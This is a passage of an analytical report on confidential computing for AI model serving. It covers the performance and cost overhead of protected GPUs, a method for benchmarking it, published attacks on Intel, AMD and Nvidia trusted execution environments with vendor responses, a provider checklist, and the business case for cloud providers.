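Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists a separate on-demand surcharge for confidential computing of $0.98 an hour for an H100, plus small amounts for each virtual processor and gigabyte of memory. For the machine that Wang and colleagues tested, with 26 virtual processors and 234 GB of memory, the surcharge comes to about $1.10 an hour, or $800 a month. On spot machines, which are cheaper but which Google can reclaim at any time, it is about $0.44 an hour.

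Microsoft Azure prices its confidential H100 machine separately from the ordinary one. CloudPrice's price-comparison page, *Standard NCC40ads H100 v5*, lists the confidential machine at $6.98 an hour in one US region and $7.89 in two others. VPSBenchmarks' *NC40ads H100 v5 GPU Plan by Microsoft Azure* lists the ordinary machine at $6.98 but doesn't show the region. Azure therefore seems to charge nothing extra in its cheapest region, although confirming this would require both prices from Microsoft for the same region and date.

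The total cost includes the surcharge and the extra machines. If an ordinary server costs P dollars an hour and Google adds $1.10, the company in the Mistral example pays 1.177 × (P + 1.10) for the same output. If P were $10, for example, this would be $13.06, or 31 percent more. With protected and ordinary servers both at $6.98 an hour on Azure, the same output would cost $8.22, an increase of 17.7 percent due entirely to the slowdown.

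Confidential computing doesn't seem to raise the electricity bill. Asad and Grunseid found that protected B200s drew slightly less power, because they spent more time waiting. The protection reserves 700 MB of GPU memory, less than half a percent of a B200's total.

### Costs that benchmarks leave out

Confidential mode leaves engineers with fewer tools for finding faults. It disables the GPU's performance counters and the detailed tracing in Nvidia's profiler, and restricts the fine-grained timers, which can return negative values. Faulty timings can also slow ordinary operation, because some serving software times several versions of a GPU program to pick the fastest and may end up with a slow one. Engineers can still trace activity on the main processor and measure total throughput, but these often won't show which GPU operation is slow.

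Protecting the weights can also mean removing tools inside the virtual machine. Schambach and colleagues note that a Kubernetes administrator can ordinarily open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine. They therefore give the key only to the approved program and disable memory dumps, which are copies of a program's memory that engineers use to investigate crashes. Without memory dumps, the company needs good logs, and it must keep weights and customers' prompts out of them.

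Updates take longer because the company has to rebuild, audit and approve each new version of the loader. Attestation is quick, averaging 1.16 seconds in tests by Schambach and colleagues, but the checking software may lag behind new hardware. The verifier in those tests did not recognise all of the H200's measurements, so the researchers skipped the unknown ones. Skipping them is acceptable in a speed test, but a company with valuable weights would have to wait for full support or write the missing checks itself.

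Restarts can also be slow. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 59 GiB model into a B300 in confidential mode with vLLM's default loader. A loader designed for that mode cut this to 8.4 seconds. With the slower loader, a service that starts new copies of the model when demand rises would have to keep more spare servers running.

Customers who want the protection also have fewer machines to choose from. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* announced the confidential H100 machine in only three zones, although Google Cloud also runs confidential Blackwell GPUs for Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Microsoft's *NCCads H100 v5 series* offers one H100 per confidential virtual machine, while the ordinary machines in the *NCads H100 v5-series* have up to two. A model that needs two GPUs could therefore run on Azure's ordinary series but not on the confidential one.

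Larger systems can go wrong in more ways. Yin and Wang could assign the GPUs on their eight-GPU server only in groups of one, two, four or eight, and a bug in the host's management software prevented them from testing a workload on all eight. Two protected GPUs exchanged data at 510 GB per second over NVLink. With NVLink disabled, the software fell back to an ordinary network connection at about 10 MB per second, slow enough to make a shared model unusable.

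None of these studies estimate the cost of staff time. For a company with a few servers, an engineer's time could easily cost more than the lost throughput.

### How to measure the overhead of a particular workload

A company can get a more useful figure than any published one with a few days of testing.

1. Record the lengths of real prompts and answers, how many requests arrive at once, and the longest wait that users will accept. Use this load for every test.
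2. Run the same model and software with confidential mode on and off, on the same physical machine if the provider allows it. Otherwise, rent the closest pair of machines and repeat the test on several of each.
3. Tune each mode separately, because the best scheduler setting may differ. Keep a result with default settings as well, to show how much the tuning achieved.
4. Restart the machine before each run. Asad and Grunseid once measured a loss of 16 percent that was really 2 percent, because an earlier test had left the GPU in a bad state.
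5. Time the whole run with an ordinary clock, without profiling tools, and run each mode at least five times. Single runs in Asad and Grunseid's tests varied by about two percentage points.
6. Increase the number of simultaneous requests until throughput stops rising or waits become too long. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the Qwen model reached its limit at 32 requests with protection and about 40 without. At exactly 32, the typical wait for a first token was 20.8 seconds with protection and 2.9 without, so a test at only that load would have been misleading.
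7. Measure a full restart, including attestation, key release and loading the weights. Then practise a software update and the diagnosis of a deliberate fault, and record the hours that staff spend on them.

Suppose an ordinary server handles 1,000 tokens per second within the acceptable wait and a confidential server handles 920. The company would need 1,000/920 times as many servers, or about 8.7 percent more. A service that needs 20 ordinary servers at full load would need 21.7 confidential ones, so the company would rent 22 and pay any surcharge on all of them.

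## Checking whether the protection holds against known attacks

A company can't prove by testing that a TEE will keep a secret, so it depends on researchers who attack the chips and publish what they find. Since 2025, researchers have extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers with equipment costing less than $1,000, and have forged attestation reports for one generation of AMD processors using only software. The published findings on Nvidia's confidential GPUs are less severe, but a GPU's protection depends on the server's CPU. Each attack needs a particular kind of access, so the company's threat model determines which attacks matter.

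### Attacks on the memory modules

An interposer placed between a memory module and its socket can capture only encrypted data, because the processor encrypts it before sending it to memory. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung et al., 2020) showed that an attacker could still learn which memory addresses a protected program used, because the addresses were not encrypted. Users of trusted execution environments (TEEs) often dismissed such attacks as impractical outside a laboratory, partly because the equipment was thought to cost about $170,000.

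Three attacks published in 2025 were far cheaper. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, passively monitors traffic on DDR4, an older type of server memory. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirects memory accesses so that the attacker can read and change protected data. Keysight (2025), which makes test equipment, puts the cost of the devices used in these two attacks, called interposers, at $50 to $1,000. In the third attack, the WireTap team extended its method to the newer DDR5 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that hobbyists could build the device for this attack from second-hand parts for under $1,000.

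| Attack | Memory | Products affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon | Attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon, AMD SEV | Read and write access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |

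SGX, Intel's older technology, protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. It still matters to anyone who uses TDX, because TDX relies on an SGX enclave for attestation.

All three attacks require someone to open the server. For TEE.fail, the researchers also controlled the operating system, because their device could monitor only one of the server's many memory channels. An outside hacker would struggle to get both physical access and control of the operating system, which a cloud provider already has.

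### Why deterministic encryption leaks

The processors targeted in these attacks encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. The ciphertext is C = E(k, a, m), where k is the processor's secret key, a is the address and m is the data. If a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, an observer who works out which ciphertext means "yes" can read every later answer there without knowing k.

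Secret keys can leak in the same way. A program that signs a message may use a few bits of its secret key at a time to choose entries from a table. If it uses four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries, and an observer who has matched the 16 ciphertexts to their entries learns four bits of the key from each lookup. Chips that encrypt correctly and programs written to resist timing attacks are both vulnerable to this. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation.

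The encryption between the virtual machine and the GPU avoids the problem by including a counter that changes with every message. Using counters for main memory would require one for every block, which would take up space and slow each access. Intel's earlier enclaves on PC processors had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 MB. Intel switched to deterministic encryption on servers to protect up to 1 TB.

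Weights are a poor target for this method. It works on data with few possible values, whereas a 16-byte block of one-byte weights could have up to 2¹²⁸ values. In a system with an H100, the weights are also in the GPU's memory most of the time, where this kind of interposer can't reach them. An attacker would do better to steal a key and use it to persuade someone to hand over the weights.

### What one stolen attestation key is worth

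Intel's SGX and TDX attestations both depend on a key held by one Intel-signed enclave. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from a machine that Intel's attestation system rated fully up to date. They could then use it to falsely attest that any program was running in a genuine TEE, even if the program was running on a computer with no protection.

The company's key service encrypts the weights' decryption key with the public key in the processor's report. An attacker who forged a report could put their own public key in it, and the service would then send them the decryption key in a form they could use to decrypt the weights file.

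Checking the GPU as well wouldn't necessarily expose the fraud. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a GPU in a different computer as if it were their own. They passed Nvidia's check while running workloads, including the front end of a language model, without any TEE protection. They exploited the GPU's reliance on the processor's TEE, without extracting a key from the GPU.

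The stolen key also works away from the machine it came from. If the company's key service accepts any genuine Intel processor, an attacker can buy a server, extract its key in private, and use it to forge the reports needed to request the key that decrypts the weights. The attacker would still need a copy of the encrypted file and a way to contact the key service, but would never have to enter the data centre where the model runs, so the company's guards there could not prevent the key extraction.

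The company can prevent this by accepting attestations only from a list of processors in places it trusts. Chuang and colleagues recommend this as the stricter of two remedies. The other is to verify that a machine is in a secure cloud facility. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes a way to tie a confidential virtual machine's attestation to a known data centre, and Intel says platform owners can use certificates to show which machines they control. With a list, an attacker has to extract a key from a listed processor, which the provider operating those processors could still do.

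### How Intel and AMD replied

Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM fell outside the protection its memory encryption offers, and that it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. It pointed to a 2021 publication that already stated these limits. In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirmed which newer processors were affected and kept the same position. It also told the researchers that it could not fix the memory encryption with a microcode update, a change to the processor's low-level instructions.

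AMD gave a similar answer, according to *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). The company plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP's threat model excludes physical attacks.

Newer chips offer partial improvements. Intel says an integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory accesses. But Intel lists the same processors as affected by TEE.fail, which only reads memory traffic. AMD's Zen 5 processors can hide a virtual machine's ciphertext from the host's software, but Chuang and colleagues got around this by reading the ciphertext from the memory bus. They tested Intel and AMD processors, so their results don't show whether Nvidia's Vera processor, used in the Vera Rubin racks, has the same weakness. A customer should ask Nvidia whether Vera's memory encryption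 is deterministic.

The vendors' replies are consistent with their documentation. However, at SL4 and above, RAND requires a TEE to resist physical attack, and the SL5 draft assumes that attackers can reach the chip. The Intel and AMD processors covered by these replies can't meet RAND's requirement alone, so a company that needs strong protection has to rely on the building, the guards and the people who operate the server.

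### Software attacks on AMD and Intel processors

A software attack can be worse than a physical one because the attacker may be able to repeat it remotely on thousands of machines. Vendors include software attacks in their threat models and usually release fixes. A recent attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors is an important exception.

AMD tries to prevent a server with old, vulnerable firmware from claiming to run a newer version. Each version has its own signing key, which the chip derives from a secret root seed by repeated hashing. If sₙ is the secret for version n, the secret for the previous version is sₙ₋₁ = H(sₙ), where H is a hash function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Someone who breaks into version 5 can therefore calculate the secret for version 4 but not for version 6. Anyone who has the root seed can calculate the secrets for every version.

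In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted this seed from Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They needed full control of the host, including its firmware, but no physical access or special equipment. They combined a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021 with missing write protection on the part of the chip that stores the seed. With the seed, an attacker can forge a valid report for any firmware version, including one that fixes the original flaw.

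AMD published a security notice about the first step of the attack in May 2026. It told Shen and Qin that the second step needed no action because it depended on the first, which used a known vulnerability. This response does little to protect customers, because the flaw is in code that AMD cannot change after manufacture, and an attacker who has the seed can make an old version look new. A model owner should exclude Milan processors from its key-release policy. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so it isn't evidence that later generations have the same flaw.

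AMD has fixed many other weaknesses. Shen and Qin review several, including CacheWarp, in which a malicious host could roll back part of a virtual machine's work, and RMPocalypse, in which it could tamper with the table that records the owner of each page of memory. AMD responded with firmware and microcode updates that carry higher version numbers. A customer benefits from these fixes only if its key service rejects the old versions.

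*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes a flaw that might let a malicious tenant, running code in its own confidential virtual machine, leak the memory of the TDX module one bit at a time. The TDX module is the software that isolates all the confidential virtual machines on the server. Intel published advisories for this flaw and a related one. A customer who rents a whole machine is not exposed to other tenants, but is still exposed to the provider.

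Efficient serving software can also create leaks that the chip maker's updates don't fix. Some programs save work by skipping the weights that a particular prompt doesn't need. In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) showed that a malicious host could reconstruct prompts and answers almost perfectly by observing which parts of memory such a program used inside an Intel TDX virtual machine. They monitored only 100 neurons (individual units within a layer), which slowed the service by 3.7 to 7.2 percent. The attack was done without physical access, on a model running on the main processor rather than a GPU.

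Jo and colleagues assumed the attacker already had the base model's weights, as with a public model, so the attack threatens users more than the company's secret weights. The company should still check whether its serving software skips weights this way, because it could easily mistake a slowdown of a few percent for ordinary variation.

### Recovering weights from indirect signals

Several studies have recovered model weights through side channels, which are by-products of computation such as memory access patterns and power use. The models were usually much smaller than commercial language models.

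*HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) exploited deterministic encryption to attack neural networks in TEEs. The researchers trained a separate network to generate weights for an imitation of the protected model from patterns in the ciphertext. The imitations were not exact copies, but they reached 77 to 97 percent accuracy on test data, even though the attacker had not queried the victim model or known its structure. AMD's ciphertext hiding now addresses this type of attack when the attacker has only software access, but an interposer can restore the leak.

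*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes a way to recover weights from an Intel SGX enclave. A malicious operating system tracked which memory a small neural network used as it processed different inputs. The attack recovered the weights of the first layer with an average error under 1 percent. A modern language model has dozens of layers and billions of weights, so this result doesn't show that the method would work on one.

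GPUs also give off electromagnetic signals as they compute. *Kraken* (2026) reports the first evidence that an antenna at a distance can pick up these signals from a language model running on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Detecting a signal is much easier than recovering weights from it, but *Kraken* points out that an attacker may need only a small part of a model. If a company has customised a public model, a thief can download the original and steal only the changes.

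A common way to customise a model is to store the changes to each large grid of weights as two narrow grids. For an 8,192 by 8,192 grid, which contains about 67 million weights, the changes might take up only 262,144 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many. An attacker who can download the public model needs to steal only these changes, so a company that customises public models should take side channels more seriously than one that trained its entire model in secret.

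*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that extracting weights from power measurements is harder than extracting an encryption key. A key might have 256 bits, and the attacker can check whether the recovered key works. A model with 70 billion one-byte weights has 560 billion bits to recover. None of the side-channel attacks described here recovered a full language model from a TEE, so stealing the decryption key remains the more immediate danger.

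### Leaks in and around the GPU

Gu and colleagues also examined six routes that data takes between the virtual machine and the H100. They found that commands sent to the GPU's management processor were encrypted, but the host could see much of the bookkeeping for them. By changing that information, the host might reorder, repeat or skip commands. Some signals used while wiping memory were also unprotected.

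Gu and colleagues also recorded 4,394 memory transfers between the driver and the management processor. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so a host that measures the time might infer a transfer's size. None of these leaks revealed any weights. The researchers reported the leaks to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the bookkeeping data and disguising the timing.

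The weights travel by a different route, through Nvidia's closed CUDA software. Gu and colleagues marked the security of that route as unknown, so their list of minor leaks is less reassuring about weights than it might seem. Nvidia could help by letting independent experts examine the software.

Sharing a GPU adds risks. Nvidia's GH200 combines a processor and a GPU, and can be divided into partitions for different customers. *PAGE404* (2026) shows that one customer could observe another's activity through the system that moves data between the two chips' memories. The attack identified which of ten programs the other customer was running with 94 percent accuracy. Nvidia acknowledged the findings.

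Two cooperating programs in separate partitions could also use this system to pass messages at up to 15,500 bits per second, with an error rate of about 5 percent. At that speed, a malicious program that already had access to 70 GB of weights would need about 14 months to send them, not counting error correction. But the messages would bypass a cap on network traffic. Renting the whole GPU prevents this by removing the other partition.

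The encryption and firewall of confidential mode should stop two serious attacks on ordinary GPUs, both cited in *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026). Hermes reconstructed neural networks exactly from unencrypted traffic between a processor and a GPU. In TunnelS, someone who controls the GPU driver on the host copies weights out of the GPU's memory while the connection is idle.

Jain and colleagues describe the HBM in both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs as access-controlled but unencrypted, which adds to the evidence that the B200 does not encrypt its HBM. Their defence scatters the weights around GPU memory so that a thief who copies the memory can't easily reassemble them. They present it as a way to make theft harder, and it fails if the attacker controls the serving machine's operating system.

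Some products keep part of the model on a protected processor and send most of the arithmetic to an ordinary GPU outside the TEE, using random noise to disguise the data. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) identifies weaknesses in this approach. A provider may describe such a system as "TEE-protected", so a customer should ask which parts of the model reach the GPU and in what form.

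### How much a guarded data centre helps

Intel and AMD expect data-centre operators to provide physical security, which is a reasonable defence against outsiders. The parts for an interposer cost less than $1,000, but to use one in a well-run data centre, a thief would have to get past the guards, find the right server, open it and install the device without being noticed.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a weaker defence against the operator's own staff than against outsiders. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE is supposed to separate the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it. When the chip maker excludes physical attacks from its threat model, the operator again becomes responsible for part of the chip's security, and the model owner has to trust the party it bought the TEE to guard against.

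How serious this problem is depends on who at the operator is hostile. A single technician may have legitimate reasons to open servers and replace memory, but the operator can record the work, let the model owner inspect the machine, and require two people to be present. These measures are much less useful if the operator's managers are involved, since managers control the guards and the recordings. A state that controls the site could order staff to cooperate and keep quiet. A model owner that fears this state should put the server somewhere else, because there is currently no evidence that commercial memory encryption would keep the state out.

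The model owner can also look for signs of tampering. Installing an interposer normally requires switching off the server, so an unexplained restart is a reason to withhold the key until someone has inspected the machine. But an attacker could have extracted the processor's key before the owner rented the server, and nothing unusual would appear in the owner's logs. Before adding a processor to the approved list, the owner should therefore find out who has had custody of it since it left the factory.

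None of this helps much against a customer that owns the server, such as the bank. A regulator that relies on a chip's reports would have a similar problem if the chip's owner wanted to deceive the regulator.

### A checklist for judging a provider's claim

The company should ask for written answers about the exact machines it will rent, because a general statement about "confidential AI" may describe a different product.

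| Question for the provider | A good answer | A reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| What do you protect, and from whom? | Weights and prompts, each with a list of the attackers covered | "Your data is encrypted at all times" |
| Which processor, GPU and firmware versions will we get? | Exact models and versions, with a sample attestation report | AMD Milan, or a promise that any suitable machine will do |
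| Does the TEE include the GPU? | Yes, with a list of encrypted and unencrypted links and memories | Only the processor or part of the model is protected |
| Which attacks do the chip makers exclude? | The manufacturers' own threat models, and the provider's measures for the gaps | No mention of physical attacks |
| Which machines can receive our key? | Only individual processors that we have approved | Any processor with a valid certificate |
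| Who else can use the hardware? | Nobody | Other customers have virtual machines or GPU partitions on it |
| Who can open the servers? | Named roles, two people present, and records that we can inspect | "Only authorised personnel" |
| Who has tested the system? | Independent experts, with a published scope and the versions they tested | Only the vendor, or tests on an older generation |
| What happens when researchers find a new flaw? | A deadline for updates, notice to customers and a way to block old versions | Customers have to follow the chip makers' announcements themselves |
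| What happens if someone steals an attestation key? | The provider tells us at once, and we can stop key release ourselves | The provider relies on the chip maker to revoke the key |

The company can verify some of these answers itself by comparing the attestation report with the promised hardware and checking that its key service refuses a genuine processor that isn't on the approved list. It can't test whether the provider's staff are honest or whether a state could compel them. If its threat model includes dishonest staff or state compulsion, it should keep its most valuable weights off that provider's machines, even if every attestation passes.

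## Working out what a cloud provider gains by building it

A cloud provider that has filled its data centres with recent Nvidia GPUs already owns most of the circuits needed to lock its own staff out of them. It still has to pay engineers to make the protection work, set machines aside for it, and satisfy customers who ask hard questions. Whether this is worth doing depends on four yearly amounts:

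net gain = M + A − E − C

M is the margin (income minus running costs) from customers who would not join or stay without the protection. A is the loss the provider avoids because dishonest staff and intruders can no longer read customers' data. E is the cost of engineering, audits and support. C is the income the provider gives up because its protected machines do less paid work.

M is the hardest of these to estimate. Providers like to announce the customers they have won, but a customer who asks for the protection might have signed up even if the provider didn't offer it.

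### How a customer's request reached the chip

At an October 2025 workshop, elsiejang1 learned that Nvidia had started researching confidential computing for GPUs six years earlier because one customer asked for it. This account is second-hand and doesn't name the customer. It may have been Microsoft, whose researchers published the Graviton design for a GPU TEE in 2018, but that is a guess.

Microsoft had a reason to want hardware protection for GPUs. Its Azure cloud already rented out confidential virtual machines, but they protected only the main processor, so customers could not use them for work that needed GPUs. In 2022, Microsoft described hospitals that train models on patient records, banks that judge borrowers from bank statements and tax returns, and Bosch, which was training driving software on video that showed people's faces and licence plates. European data protection law requires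 a legal basis for using such video, and Bosch could hardly get consent from every pedestrian its test cars filmed. The alternative was to show, among other things, that no less intrusive method would work, and limiting the video to approved programs would support that argument.

Microsoft didn't want the protection to slow the GPU much, increase its power needs or require major changes to the chip. Nvidia's first version avoided major chip changes by reusing the A100's existing film-protection circuits, which needed only new firmware. Nvidia called it Ampere Protected Memory, after the chip's generation. It hid data but not program code, and it could not guarantee that nobody had tampered with either. Azure offered it to selected customers on virtual machines with up to four A100s, and Nvidia asked them for feedback.

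Full support came with the next generation, the H100. Nvidia's confidential computing engineers asked for the necessary circuits late in the chip's hardware development, and its designers managed to fit them in. Microsoft says the two companies had by then worked together for three years. According to the release history in Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper, early access began in July 2023 and general access in February 2024, more than four years after the customer's request. The H100 still lacked one item on Microsoft's 2022 list, hardware encryption between GPUs, which arrived with Blackwell.

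This history suggests that a large cloud customer can influence a chip's design, but that the provider may wait years for the result. A Google representative told elsiejang1 at the workshop that more demand might also put confidential computing on the TPU's development plan.

### What the three largest clouds sell

| Provider | What it sells | Customers it serves or has in mind | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
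| Microsoft | Confidential virtual machines with an H100, and protected databases, containers and key storage | Government, finance and healthcare | One GPU per confidential virtual machine |
| Google | Confidential virtual machines with Nvidia GPUs, and Gemini models for customers' own premises | Apple, and businesses with strict rules about where data goes | No confidential computing on TPUs as of October 2025 |
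| Amazon | Isolation from its staff through the Nitro System, and attestation before weights are decrypted | Cloud customers in general, including Anthropic | No memory encryption found on its Trainium and Inferentia chips |

elsiejang1 supplied the entries on TPUs and Amazon's chips, and relied on public documentation for the latter. Customers who rent Nvidia GPUs from Amazon can combine Nitro's isolation with Nvidia's own protection.

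A provider that rents out Nvidia GPUs gets the protection circuits with the chip, so its engineering costs are mainly software, testing and operations. Google and Amazon would also have to design the circuits for their own accelerators. They can send customers who need the protection to their Nvidia machines, which weakens the case for investing in those circuits.

Named customers show that some organisations want the protection, but not how many do. A provider can learn more from its own records, such as how many contracts it lost because it lacked the feature, and how many customers with access turn it on.

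### Regulated customers who want their data hidden

Apple is Google's most prominent customer for this protection. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop, and until June 2026 it ran only in Apple's own data centres. Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it would also run new workloads on Google Cloud. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes the design's three layers of hardware trust, which come from Nvidia's GPUs, Intel's processors and Google's Titan security chip.

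Apple requires that nobody have privileged access to the running system. Google could hardly have won this work without confidential computing, so the deal is good evidence that M can be large. The companies did not give the deal's value in their announcements.

They do show how much work such a customer can demand. Besides using confidential computing, Apple keeps a permanent, verifiable record of every piece of Google hardware in the system. Where a compromised component could leak users' data, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent manufacturers. It also publishes the software for inspection and gives outside researchers access to live machines. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) explains that Google and Apple built an open-source version of the host software so that outsiders could check that too. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, both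 Google engineers, say the work will benefit all Google Cloud customers. If so, Google can spread the cost over many contracts, but a smaller provider that built the same system for a single customer could not.

Cohere's Model Vault, a cheaper example, gives each customer a dedicated copy of Cohere's models. In September 2026 Cohere added an encrypted tier to the service that uses Intel or AMD processors with Nvidia GPUs. Kerner reports that the tier went live at no extra charge, so Cohere has to recover its costs from customers it would otherwise have lost or never won. Cohere says each answer comes with an attestation report. It also plans to make the serving software open source so auditors can check that the software doesn't log or export data. Until then, outside auditors have less evidence to examine.

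Kerner also cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after a change to Anthropic's data retention policy. Nvidia moved sensitive work to its own models. These customers changed their purchases because of what data a supplier could keep, which is stronger evidence that privacy matters to them than a survey in which they say it does. It doesn't prove that confidential computing would have prevented the restrictions, because Anthropic would also have had to give up retaining the data.

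Without hardware protection, some regulated customers may buy nothing. GitLab (2026), which sells tools for software developers, describes banks, medical-device makers and defence contractors that cannot send source code to an outside AI service. They could buy their own GPUs, but they would need staff to run them and would probably still have older models. GitLab now lets these customers use Privatemode, a service that runs models inside confidential computing hardware. GitLab has an interest in describing the problem this way, but if it is right, nearly all of the income from such customers counts towards M.

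### AI developers who fear theft by their host

AI developers have publicly asked for this protection. elsiejang1 notes that OpenAI put confidential computing on accelerators first in its 2024 list of infrastructure needs, and that Google DeepMind included TPUs with confidential computing in the highest security level of its 2024 safety framework. Nvidia's Confidential Bare Metal is meant for these customers and, according to Nvidia, lets the developer operate and verify the server itself.

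Developers' current choices of cloud give a provider less reason to expect that hardware protection will win their business. Anthropic trains and runs models on Amazon's chips and Google's TPUs despite the gaps in their protection. CoreWeave says that nine of the ten leading model developers already use its cloud, which doesn't yet offer its planned protection for data in use. Fear of the host evidently hasn't kept these companies away. They may trust contracts and guards, or have too few alternatives while chips are scarce.

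The protection could still affect how much developers rent and where. A developer that keeps its best model on its own machines and sends older ones to outside providers might send the best one too if those providers offered confidential computing. Lambda, a neocloud that offers hardware attestation on its bare-metal servers, says it is rarely the only provider for customers at the largest scale. A developer that already uses several providers can move work between them fairly easily, so a provider could win a larger share of its spending by offering a security feature.

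Demand for protection may also rise with the value of the weights. VentureBeat cites Epoch AI research showing that the cost of training frontier models has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, the successor to a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $1.4 billion three years later. Developers would then have more reason to pay for protection, though a provider can't work out from training costs how much they would pay.

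### Placing models on customers' premises and in national clouds

Some customers won't use a public cloud, however well it hides their data. They want the model in their own data centre or in a cloud inside their country, and NVIDIA says this often limits them to open models or ones they build themselves. The owner of a proprietary model can sell to these customers only if it is willing to put its weights on their machines.

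IT-Online reports that customers with strict security or data sovereignty rules had been unable to use Google's Gemini models until Google offered to run them on the customers' premises, on Nvidia's Blackwell servers. Nvidia says the protection hides prompts and fine-tuning data, and helps stop unauthorised people from reading or altering the model. Google is both the cloud provider and the model owner, so its gain includes income from a model it might otherwise have kept in its own data centres.

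Other companies are making similar offers. According to NVIDIA, Dell and SpaceXAI protect SpaceXAI's models on servers in customers' buildings, and Deepgram and Fortanix do the same for speech models in regulated industries. These are a supplier's success stories, and they don't include sales figures. Help Net Security reports that customers are asking AI developers for models they can run on their own infrastructure, including sovereign clouds, which keep data within a country's legal borders.

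Selling models on servers in customers' own buildings offers new income but carries the greatest risk, because the customer has physical possession of the server. Before Google ships a model this way, it should compare the income with what it would lose if the weights leaked. Gemini also earns money in Google's public cloud, so a leak from one customer's building could reduce sales everywhere.

### Limiting what staff, intruders and courts can obtain

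A provider also benefits from being unable to read its customers' data. Dishonest staff and intruders get only encrypted memory, and so does a court or security agency that orders the provider to copy the contents of a running virtual machine. The provider can tell customers that it has little to hand over, and a foreign government choosing a provider may value that more than a promise to resist such orders.

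A customer may want protection even against government orders to its cloud provider, as Apple's arrangement with Google shows. Apple's devices accept only server software that Apple has approved, wherever the server is, so Google can't comply with an order by quietly installing a different version. The arrangement also requires two independent manufacturers, which makes it harder for a government to get what it wants by pressuring a single company.

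A state could still order the provider to attach an interposer to a server. In discussing US plans to export chips, models and data centres together, elsiejang1 raises the risk that governments could compel staff to help them. American cloud companies would operate machines in partner countries, where local employees might have to cooperate with their own intelligence services. When the provider estimates A for these sites, it should treat confidential computing as one of several defences.

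The provider can estimate A by multiplying the yearly chance of an incident by the resulting loss and by the share of that loss the protection would prevent. All three numbers are hard to find. IBM and other companies publish surveys of what data breaches cost, but many of these companies sell security products, and an average breach may be very different from the theft of a frontier model. The provider should count only its own losses, such as compensation and cancelled contracts, even though a stolen model could harm the public far more.

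### What a neocloud gains against larger clouds

CoreWeave announced its Zero Trust AI Framework on 21 October 2026. Only one of the framework's six layers would stop an administrator from reading decrypted weights in memory, and CoreWeave does not yet offer that layer.

| Layer | What it does | Status at the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Key Access | Lets customers protect stored data with keys from their own key system | Described as available |
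| Zero Node Access | Lets staff into a customer's server only when the customer authorises it | Described as available |
| Zero Trust Infrastructure | Provides attestation of the hardware, which customers can require before releasing a key | Described as available |
| Zero In-Use Access | Applies Nvidia's confidential computing to processors, GPUs and the links between GPUs | Intended, with selected bare-metal servers first |
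| Zero Model Data | Rules out using customers' prompts, data or weights to train CoreWeave's models | A policy, with no technical enforcement described |
| Zero Trust Network Encryption | Encrypts traffic across CoreWeave's main network | Described as available |

CoreWeave plans to extend the protection to Nvidia's HGX Rubin NVL8 servers, due in its cloud in the last quarter of 2026, and later to workloads that run on Kubernetes. A customer who signed up at the announcement could control the key to its stored weights, but would still depend on CoreWeave's access rules once the server had decrypted them. Zero Model Data is a promise by CoreWeave about its own behaviour, although Chen Goldberg, a CoreWeave executive, says security can't rest on such promises.

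The company also presents itself as "an AI cloud, not a competing model provider", unlike companies such as Google, which rents machines to AI developers and sells Gemini in competition with them. A developer may reasonably prefer a host with no use for its methods. However, confidential computing could weaken this advantage, because if the hardware prevents the host from reading the weights, it matters less whether the host is a rival. Large clouds that sell their own models may therefore gain more from the protection than neoclouds do.

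Customers also usually choose neoclouds for reasons other than security. In Computer Weekly's *Neoclouds*, analysts point to the high prices of large clouds, shortages of accelerators and the unpredictable performance of shared machines. The article also cites a Gartner estimate that neoclouds will have about 20 percent of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030, or about $53 billion. A feature that moved 1 percent of that spending from one company to another would be worth about $530 million a year to the company that gained it. A neocloud is unlikely to keep such an advantage for long, because its rivals can buy the same Nvidia chips.

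### Whether customers want to protect weights or user data

The best-documented demand is for hiding users' data. Microsoft's early examples involved data about patients, borrowers and pedestrians, and GitLab's involve source code. Cohere and Apple fit this pattern too. NVIDIA says Apple and Google jointly built the models for Private Cloud Compute, so hiding the weights from Google is very unlikely to be the main purpose.

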